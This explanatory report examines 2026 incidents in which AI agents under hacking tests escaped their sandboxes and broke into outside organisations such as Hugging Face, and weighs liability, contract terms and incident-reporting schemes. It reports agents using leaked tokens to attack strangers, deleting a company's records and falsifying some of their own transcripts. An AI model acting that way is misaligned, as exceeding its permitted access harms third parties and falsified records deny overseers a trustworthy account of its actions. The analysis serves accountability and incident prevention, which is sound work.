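Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for considerably more, including $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, ITPro reported. OpenAI did not answer ITPro's questions before publication. Computing power would be more flexible than model access if Hugging Face could run any model on it, including the open model that had helped it. Credits that worked only with OpenAI's models would have much the same drawbacks as the access programme.

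The request was for investment in future defence and probably didn't measure what the break-in cost. A developer may have good reasons to fund better security for everyone, but it should pay for the clean-up separately, based on the victim's records of hours worked and money spent.

### Repairs at OpenAI and the conditions for restarting

After locking down the models, OpenAI had to repair its own research network. It reinstalled the compromised machines and started fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said on 26 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming.

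At the time of the technical report, ExploitGym was still disabled, and lower-risk hacking tests needed their own approval. OpenAI approves each type of work separately and sets conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. These are sensible things to check before restarting work, but OpenAI has not published what result would count as a pass.

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would make the test less useful for measuring the strongest models. It would be better to let an agent report that it is stuck and stop, and to confirm that it does so before the full test resumes.

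OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but a developer has to measure the tendency under the conditions of the hacking test itself. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough with so many agents running. If one agent in a hundred would attack an outside system, the reduction would leave one in ten thousand, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the week of the attack.

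An outsider could check the main repairs without receiving the model or its training secrets:

| Condition for restarting | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| No copy of the suspect model is running | Compare the list of saved versions with records of every job on the company's computers |
| The agents' old access no longer works | Watch staff try the old keys on OpenAI's own systems |
| The test environment is sealed | Try to reach a server that the checker controls from inside the environment |
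| Somebody will stop a suspicious run | Hold an unannounced drill and time the response |
| Agents stop when a task is impossible | Choose some unsolvable tasks and read the transcripts |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of its foundation's board, already oversees this work, but the committee belongs to the organisation it is checking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could carry out the checks and send the results to the organisations that the model attacked, which have the most reason to worry about another attack.

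### Does a break-in by a model count as a crime?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. For it to apply to the Hugging Face case, the access must have been unauthorised, the law must treat it as an act of OpenAI or one of its employees, and that company or person must have intended it.

The access was almost certainly unauthorised. A prosecutor could also argue that the model was OpenAI's tool, since someone who launches a program to break into computers is still to blame for the break-in. Intent would be harder to prove, because OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice machines. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the law requires someone to "knowingly" hack a website, and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

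One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, but that doesn't show that any employee knew. The alert of 27 June doesn't either, because it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. A prosecutor would have a much better case if a developer learned that its model was in someone else's systems and let the run continue. US courts can also treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, so refusing to look at alerts isn't a safe defence.

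According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI linked the attack to its own model. A prosecution would not necessarily lead to compensation for the damage. Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they must prove the intent that its offences require, and they cannot use the act to bring claims for negligent software design.

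### Negligence and contract

A civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent. The victim generally has to prove four things, and this table shows how they apply to the 2026 cases.

| What the victim must prove | Hugging Face | Organisations attacked in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owed it a duty of care | Arguable, because an escaped hacking model will predictably attack strangers | Arguable for the same reason |
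| The developer or contractor was careless | Staff let a run continue on 27 June, and OpenAI restarted tests on 7 July | Nobody noticed the open internet connection |
| The carelessness caused the loss | Likely if a longer pause would have prevented the attack, though the agents used unknown flaws | Strong, because a closed connection would have stopped the models |
| The law compensates that type of loss | Uncertain for staff time and precautionary repairs | Stronger where the model deleted records, but still uncertain |

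OpenAI could answer the allegation of carelessness by saying that it had tested its sandbox and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. That defence is fair for the first escape but weaker for July, because by then agents had already reached the internet and taken control of the package relay. A victim's lawyer would also quote OpenAI's concession that early signals "should have" led to a quicker response.

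Lowenstein Sandler notes that the prompts in Irregular's tests did not limit where the models could look. Adding an explicit list of permitted targets would have taken almost no effort. A model might still have gone beyond the list, but leaving it out makes it harder to argue that everyone took reasonable care.

The type of loss could be the hardest part of a negligence claim. Courts in many US states restrict claims for financial loss when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Hugging Face's rebuilt servers may not count as damaged property if the hardware still worked. A company whose records Claude deleted has a better argument that its property was damaged, though courts differ on whether data counts as property.

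Hugging Face might also be able to claim for breach of contract. OpenAI was its customer, and online platforms usually forbid customers to break into their systems. If the contract covered the agents' conduct, Hugging Face might not have to prove carelessness, although contracts often cap how much a customer can owe. The companies attacked in Irregular's tests may have had no contract with anyone involved.

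The contractor's share depends partly on who controlled the faulty setting and who should have checked it. A victim should not have to wait for the companies to work out that share. The developer commissioned the test and will use the results, so it should pay the victim first and then recover the contractor's share.

Courts can issue orders as well as award money. The civil suit against OpenAI seeks an order to stop further hacking, which could protect future targets but would not by itself pay for past repairs.

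### When the victim had a weak password

A developer may argue that the victim made the attack easy, for example with a weak password or, as in one of Anthropic's cases, an exposed debugging page. Such weaknesses did not give Claude permission to enter, but they may reduce the victim's compensation. Most US states lower an award when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the loss, and a few can deny compensation altogether.

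The developer also knew that such weaknesses were common. A hacking test is partly meant to find out whether a model can exploit them, so an escaped model can be expected to look for a weak password. It is fair to reduce compensation modestly if the victim ignored a serious warning, but not because a small company lacked the defences of a large one.

The reduction should depend on whose mistake it was. Some of the credentials that OpenAI's agents used belonged to Hugging Face's users, so Hugging Face was not necessarily at fault for their exposure. Lowenstein Sandler observes that the security company's scanner worked as designed when it ran Claude's harmful package, though it still became part of the attack path.

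The victim can claim for extra work that the break-in made necessary, such as replacing hundreds of keys over a weekend. It should pay for anything it had already planned to do, such as replacing an exposed password or buying new monitoring software, because the developer doesn't owe the victim a better security system than the victim had before.

### The SAFE AI Act and strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim must prove that the defendant caused the loss but doesn't have to prove carelessness. US courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives. The usual modern version requires a serious risk of physical harm, so courts are less likely to extend it to hacking tests, and legislators would probably have to do so instead.

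The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the boldest proposal in Congress so far. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.

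That would remove the defence that works best under computer-crime law. It looks like strict liability, but its effect would depend on whether a developer could avoid liability by proving it had taken care, and on which losses the victim could claim. The bill also provides for civil penalties, which normally go to the government. Most of the bill's measures would be delayed by 18 months, so it offers little to the victims of 2026.

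Other proposals fit these incidents less well, or are at an early stage:

- Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, counts a developer that runs its own system as a "deployer", according to the text from the Senate Judiciary Committee. But its test for a defective design, reproduced on congress.wiki, looks at the moment of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI never meant to sell its prototype.
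- The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model state law that would spare victims from proving negligence or a defect. It covers only catastrophic harm, so it would probably not have helped Hugging Face.
- The EU has no equivalent, since the proposed AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for liability rules and a debate over who should answer for harm during testing.

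The best argument for strict liability here is that the victim can't see the evidence. Outsiders know about the decision on 27 June because OpenAI described it, and another developer might not disclose a similar decision. The victim also had no chance to refuse the test or negotiate a price for the risk.

Strict liability could also improve safety. Lawfare argues that the prospect of court judgments or costly settlements can push companies to take better precautions. Under negligence, a developer mainly needs to take the precautions a court would expect. If it has to pay for every break-in, it also has a reason to look for new precautions and to ask whether each test is worth the risk.

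Critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about an earlier California bill, considers this the strongest objection and replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause. The reply is less convincing for safety tests than for products. A developer would pay the whole cost of an accident during a test but share the benefit of finding a dangerous ability before release with the public, so it might test less.

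That danger is smaller if the same rule covers released models, because a developer that skipped a test could owe more later. Strict liability would still give developers a reason not to search old transcripts for victims. But once a victim has come forward, the developer would have less reason to hide its mistakes, since it would have to pay either way.

A reasonable compromise would be strict liability for the direct cost of cleaning up after an unauthorised entry, which is easier to check and insure, with negligence still required for wider losses such as lost sales. The law should still reduce damages when the victim was seriously careless, so that companies have a reason to fix weak passwords.

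### An invented loss of $600,000

Suppose a developer's test model breaks into a delivery company through an internet connection that a contractor left open. The company spends $400,000 on clean-up and loses $200,000 of business. It can't claim the $100,000 it also spends on a security upgrade that it had already planned. A court puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the contractor and 20% on the company, which had ignored a warning about a shared password.

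| Who bears the loss | Negligence, carelessness proved | Negligence, carelessness not proved | Strict liability, reduced for the victim's fault | Strict liability, no reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Contractor | $180,000 | $0 | $180,000 | $225,000 |
| Delivery company | $120,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 | $0 |

The strict-liability columns assume that the developer pays the company in full and then recovers the contractor's share. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the developer bears that share too. Under negligence, some courts would make the company bear the unpaid share instead.

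With a reduction for the victim's fault, strict liability splits the loss the same way as a successful negligence claim. The two claims differ in legal costs and in the risk of losing. If the company has an even chance of proving carelessness and would spend $150,000 on lawyers win or lose, its expected gain from suing is half of $480,000 minus the fees, or $90,000. If a strict-liability claim costs $30,000 and is certain to succeed, the company keeps $450,000.

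In a negligence claim, a court might refuse to compensate the company for lost business. The company could then recover at most $320,000, and its expected gain from suing would fall to $10,000. Many companies would not sue for that, even with a good case.

Under the compromise, the company would receive $320,000 for clean-up without having to prove carelessness, which would leave $290,000 after legal fees. It could still sue for the lost business, but an even chance of winning $160,000 would not justify another $150,000 in fees. That loss would probably go unpaid unless the developer agreed to settle.

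## Agreements to make before an incident

The delivery company in that example would probably get its money sooner if the developer and the contractor had agreed before the test which of them would pay first. Other questions that caused delays in 2026, such as whom to call and who could stop a run, are also easier to settle before an attack.

### Contacts and decision-makers

A developer needs a phone number and an email address that outsiders can use at any hour to report an attack from the developer's computers. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses even experienced researchers. The reporting forms they compared had between 7 and 53 fields. A company with an intruder in its network is unlikely to fill in 53 fields, so the first call should require only a time, a network address from the logs and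 a number to call back.

Whoever answers the line must be able to search current and recent test runs, or reach someone who can at any hour. Hugging Face's investigators had found the hostname of OpenAI's package relay before they knew whose model had attacked them. If every large developer had had such a line, Hugging Face could have given each of them the hostname, and OpenAI would have recognised it as its own.

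The developer should also name a person, and a deputy, for each urgent decision. One person's approval should be enough to stop a run or warn an outside organisation, because a mistaken stop or warning does little harm. Restarting a test can require approval from two people, neither of whom should be responsible for the model's release date. Whoever makes a decision should write it down with the time and the reason.

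### Contract terms for evaluation contractors

A contract can settle most of the points that caused trouble in Irregular's tests. The time limits here are suggestions.

| Subject | Term | Problem in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The contractor lists the permitted targets and owns every domain name it gives them. The run stops if the model tries to reach anything else. | A real company had the fictional target's name |
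| Internet access | Closed unless both companies approve specific sites. Someone from each company checks the connection before the first run and after every change. | Nobody noticed the open connection |
| Duty to tell | Whoever finds a fault telephones the other company within four hours. The contractor then calls every client that used the same environment. | Anthropic waited over a weekend before telling Irregular |
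| Warning the victim | The developer writes within a day, or else the contractor does. | OpenAI and Irregular have not said who wrote to the victims |
| Evidence | Both companies keep transcripts, network logs and test settings for two years. Either can order the other to stop deleting them. | Anthropic found its January incident in August |
| Right to publish | A week after telling its last client, the contractor may publish the fault, the dates and the number of clients and victims, without names. | Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected |
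| Compensation | The developer pays the victim and then recovers the contractor's share. The contractor carries insurance. | Nobody has said who will pay |

The contractor's duty to tell its other clients about a fault has to override the contract's confidentiality clause. Otherwise, its lawyers may spend the first day deciding whether it can call those clients. The contractor can describe the fault without saying which client found it.

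For tests that need the internet, the contract should name the sites the model may use and the person who will watch the run live.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) places contracted evaluators between a company's own testers and researchers who have no contract with it. A contractor may find it hard to negotiate the right to publish, because a firm with only a few possible customers could lose one by insisting on it. Its position would be stronger if all the large developers used the same standard terms, because then no contractor could win business by promising silence.

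### The SAFE exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the Open Secure AI Alliance's attempt to agree on some of these rules across the industry. The chip maker Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open security tools for AI, and the alliance published a draft of SAFE for comment on 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), people from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. Hugging Face had been a victim three weeks earlier, and CrowdStrike was one of the outside experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

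Members would agree to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- an AI system accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

The break-ins at Hugging Face and in Irregular's tests fit the first description easily. OpenAI's 13,000 edits to a German wiki are harder to classify, because a wiki is open to edits by strangers. The alliance should add unwanted posting to the list.

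Members would also report some near misses. Developers might resist a broad rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, argues that not every near miss or false alarm should require a formal report, though it accepts that these smaller events can still be relevant to safety. A sensible minimum would be to report any run in which a model got past a barrier meant to contain it, even if it then did nothing.

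The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A model's belief that its target was part of a simulation may explain an incident, but the developer must still report it. "Mistaken identity" would not have excused Google from reporting under this rule. The rule is right because a developer can take weeks to work out what its model believed.

After an incident, members would have to preserve prompts, any human approvals, and the agent's traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) adds system settings, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a complete timeline. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison slightly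 overstates how reliable these records are, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* argues that an event without these records may never count as an incident. A developer therefore has to start recording before the test. The draft's reviewers would also ask whether an evaluation, cloud or tool supplier had undermined a safeguard that everyone assumed was working, which is the right question for the Irregular case.

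THE Journal lists fixes that SAFE might recommend after a model enters a real system, including blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing permitted targets, having the isolation independently checked, and stopping an agent automatically when its permissions are unclear. A developer can put all of these into its next contract without waiting for the exchange to open.

### Who has joined

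The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, including Adobe, Cloudflare, Intel and Visa, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Some members do build large models, including SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists among the first partners. SAFE was still a proposal, so joining the alliance did not commit members to reporting incidents.

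On 2 September, Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance over to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. At about that time, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The exchange would be of limited use without OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have disclosed the most incidents.

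### The 2026 dates against the SAFE deadlines

This table applies the draft's deadlines retroactively, counting from the day each developer identified its incidents. The draft did not exist in July, so nobody broke its rules. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour limit for telling customers, and Axios reported the other deadlines.

| Deadline | OpenAI and Hugging Face, from 20 July | Anthropic's first three incidents, from 24 July |
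|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation: as soon as possible | Met the same day | Doubtful; Anthropic wrote after three days and had not reached one organisation by 30 July |
| Exposed customers: 72 hours | 23 July; not known | 27 July; not known |
| Confidential report to SAFE: four business days | 24 July; achievable, since OpenAI went public on 21 July | 30 July; achievable, since Anthropic went public that day |
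| Preliminary public facts: 30 days | 19 August; met on 21 July | 23 August; met on 30 July |
| Repair status: 90 days | 18 October; met on 26 August | 22 October; met on 9 September, if Anthropic's account of its security changes is enough |

The customer deadline is the hardest to check because most of the exposed customers were customers of the organisations the models attacked, and those organisations may have needed the developer's records to identify who was exposed.

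Developers would have done worse against the draft's 30-day limit for public reports in later cases. OpenAI found its models' activity on Australian government websites in mid-August, so its public report would have been due in mid-September, before it had told all the agencies. Google's would have been due in late August, but it didn't confirm its case until 18 September. Google might have argued that it didn't have to publish, because the draft asks for a public report only "when appropriate". Anthropic would have met the limit for its fourth incident only if it discovered the incident on or after 10 August.

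So the deadlines are achievable, but they would have changed little in the two best-known cases. They also start too late to deal with the longest delays. Anthropic overlooked one intrusion for seven months and could still have met every deadline.

The rule on near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had counted as a near miss, a confidential report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A reviewer at the exchange might then have asked why the run was still going. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the event as reportable and that somebody would have read the report within a week.

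### Would companies report?

SAFE is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes and near misses. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the system after he misheard an instruction and flew through the edge of restricted airspace. His report went to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA protected his identity. Because he filed promptly, he also had limited immunity from a penalty for an accidental violation.

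SAFE offers its members no such immunity. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It warns that a victim's lawyers could demand the records a company had preserved to help the industry learn. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But he was describing reactions to a draft, before any company had to hand over an embarrassing report.

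The legal risk is real but easy to overstate. American courts already expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, so the transcripts of a serious break-in would exist with or without SAFE. SAFE would add a written report in which the company explains what it did wrong, as well as records of near misses that outsiders would otherwise not have heard about.

Pilots have another reason to report, as Justin Philip Flores pointed out in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can often see a violation on their own screens, so a pilot who files a report is protecting himself over something the FAA may already know about. This reason is weaker for AI developers. The public usually learns of an AI incident only when the developer chooses to reveal it, and a developer that finds a near miss in its own logs can be fairly sure that nobody else will find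 it.

Companies would therefore probably report large incidents, which victims and journalists may uncover anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed theirs publicly without any promise of immunity, and reporting confidentially is less demanding. Companies might not report near misses, even though this is where an exchange could prevent the most harm.

### A limited protection

The aviation scheme's protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes, which suggests where to draw the line. By that standard, a model escaping its sandbox without reaching anyone else's systems is a near miss, and its developer could reasonably get some immunity for reporting it. The immunity wouldn't cover a model copying another organisation's database, because that would count as an accident.

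A law could bar regulators from fining a company over a near miss it reports within four business days. The company would lose this protection if it knew about the problem and let the run continue, or if its report left out something important. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the events of late June without fear of a fine, but it would have had a strong reason to stop the run first.

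For completed break-ins, the law could protect only the report and any analysis written solely for it. The victim could still obtain the transcripts and logs and sue for its losses. US law already protects the NTSB's final reports on air accidents in a similar way. The developer should get this protection only if it warned the victim on time.

Employees also need protection. Aviation reports usually come from individuals, but a SAFE report would come from a company whose managers may prefer to say nothing. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring might have used an exchange that accepted confidential reports from staff.

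Most of this requires legislation. SAFE's members could promise not to use one another's reports in court, but that promise wouldn't bind regulators or victims that never joined. Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after so many failures, and full immunity would be hard to defend. Protecting near misses and the text of reports is a smaller request and takes nothing away from the victims.

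Congress could also make reporting compulsory. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the test failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Compulsory reports of break-ins and protected reports of near misses would work well together, as they do in aviation.

Confidentiality is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report, and one pilot is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands. Only a few companies run tens of thousands of hacking agents at once, so readers could often guess which one a report described. The exchange may have to withhold some lessons until it can combine several cases. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with any exception narrow and limited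 in time. He adds that the company involved should not decide alone whether publication is safe.

### Choosing a coordinator

SAFE would mainly study incidents after they happen, so somebody else has to run the response on the day.

Longpre and Appel proposed an AI Disclosure Coordination Center in 2025. It would receive reports of flaws and pass them to everyone who needs to act, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the date for telling the public and handle requests for more time. They were mainly concerned with flaws that affect several companies' models at once, a problem similar to a faulty test environment shared by several developers.

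FLARE-AI, by Longpre and different colleagues, is a working version of the first step. Reporters go through eight steps, with only six compulsory fields. CERT/CC, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it. It sends reports but has no staff to telephone a victim at night or settle a dispute about dates.

| Candidate | Neutrality | Speed | Technical skill | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
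| SAFE | Fair; no single vendor would control its findings, but members wrote the rules | Reports within four business days, too slow for a first warning | Strong, through its members | None over companies that don't join |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Good in principle; depends on who pays for it | Unknown, since it is only a proposal | It would have to hire people | None |
| FLARE-AI | Good; open-source, and a reporter can stay anonymous | Fast at sending, with nobody to chase replies | A good form, but no investigators | None |
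| CERT/CC | Good; it sells no AI models | Quick to pass on reports | Long experience of software flaws, little of reading transcripts | None, but it can publish without a vendor's consent |

CERT/CC is the best choice for now because it already has staff, contacts and a reputation, and teaching its staff to read transcripts would be quicker than building a new body. FLARE-AI could supply the form, and SAFE could study the finished case. If the victim is abroad, CERT/CC can work with that country's response team. Hugging Face and CrowdStrike would need to stay out of SAFE's review of the July attack, since both had a part in it.

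Another possible candidate is Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation. Linux Foundation (2026) announced it in June as a shared response team with a single disclosure process for flaws in important open-source software. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among Akrites's backers. SAFE lacks the backing of these companies, but their models carried out most of the attacks. Akrites would suit a case in which a model had exploited open-source software, and CERT/CC should lead the response in other cases.

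None of these bodies can force a developer to hand over anything, so developers should sign an agreement with the coordinator in advance. Each would promise to tell the coordinator in confidence, within a day, which organisations its model had attacked, and to accept the coordinator's date for a joint announcement. A company that broke the agreement would at least have to explain why. If it refused to cooperate, only a regulator or a court could compel it to.

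### Practising together

The developers, their contractors and the coordinator should practise responding together twice a year. Each exercise should start at a weekend, without warning the staff on duty, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday, and a telephone number that nobody has tried may not work then.

In one possible exercise, a volunteer company calls two developers to report an intruder, giving a time and a hostname. One developer has a matching transcript planted in its records. Its staff have to find the transcript, stop a dummy run and send a first notice. Meanwhile, the contractor has to identify and call the other clients that used the same environment. Four hours from the first call to the notice would be a reasonable target.

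The organisers should build difficulties into the exercise. The person who can approve a stop might be on a plane, or the planted transcript might lack times for individual actions. On the second day, one developer could announce that it sees no need to tell the public, as Google did, while a journalist asks the contractor how many clients were involved. The participants would then find out whether their contracts let the contractor answer.

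The volunteer should sometimes be a small business with no security staff. If the owner can't understand the first notice or still doesn't know which password to change, the developer should rewrite the notice before a real incident.
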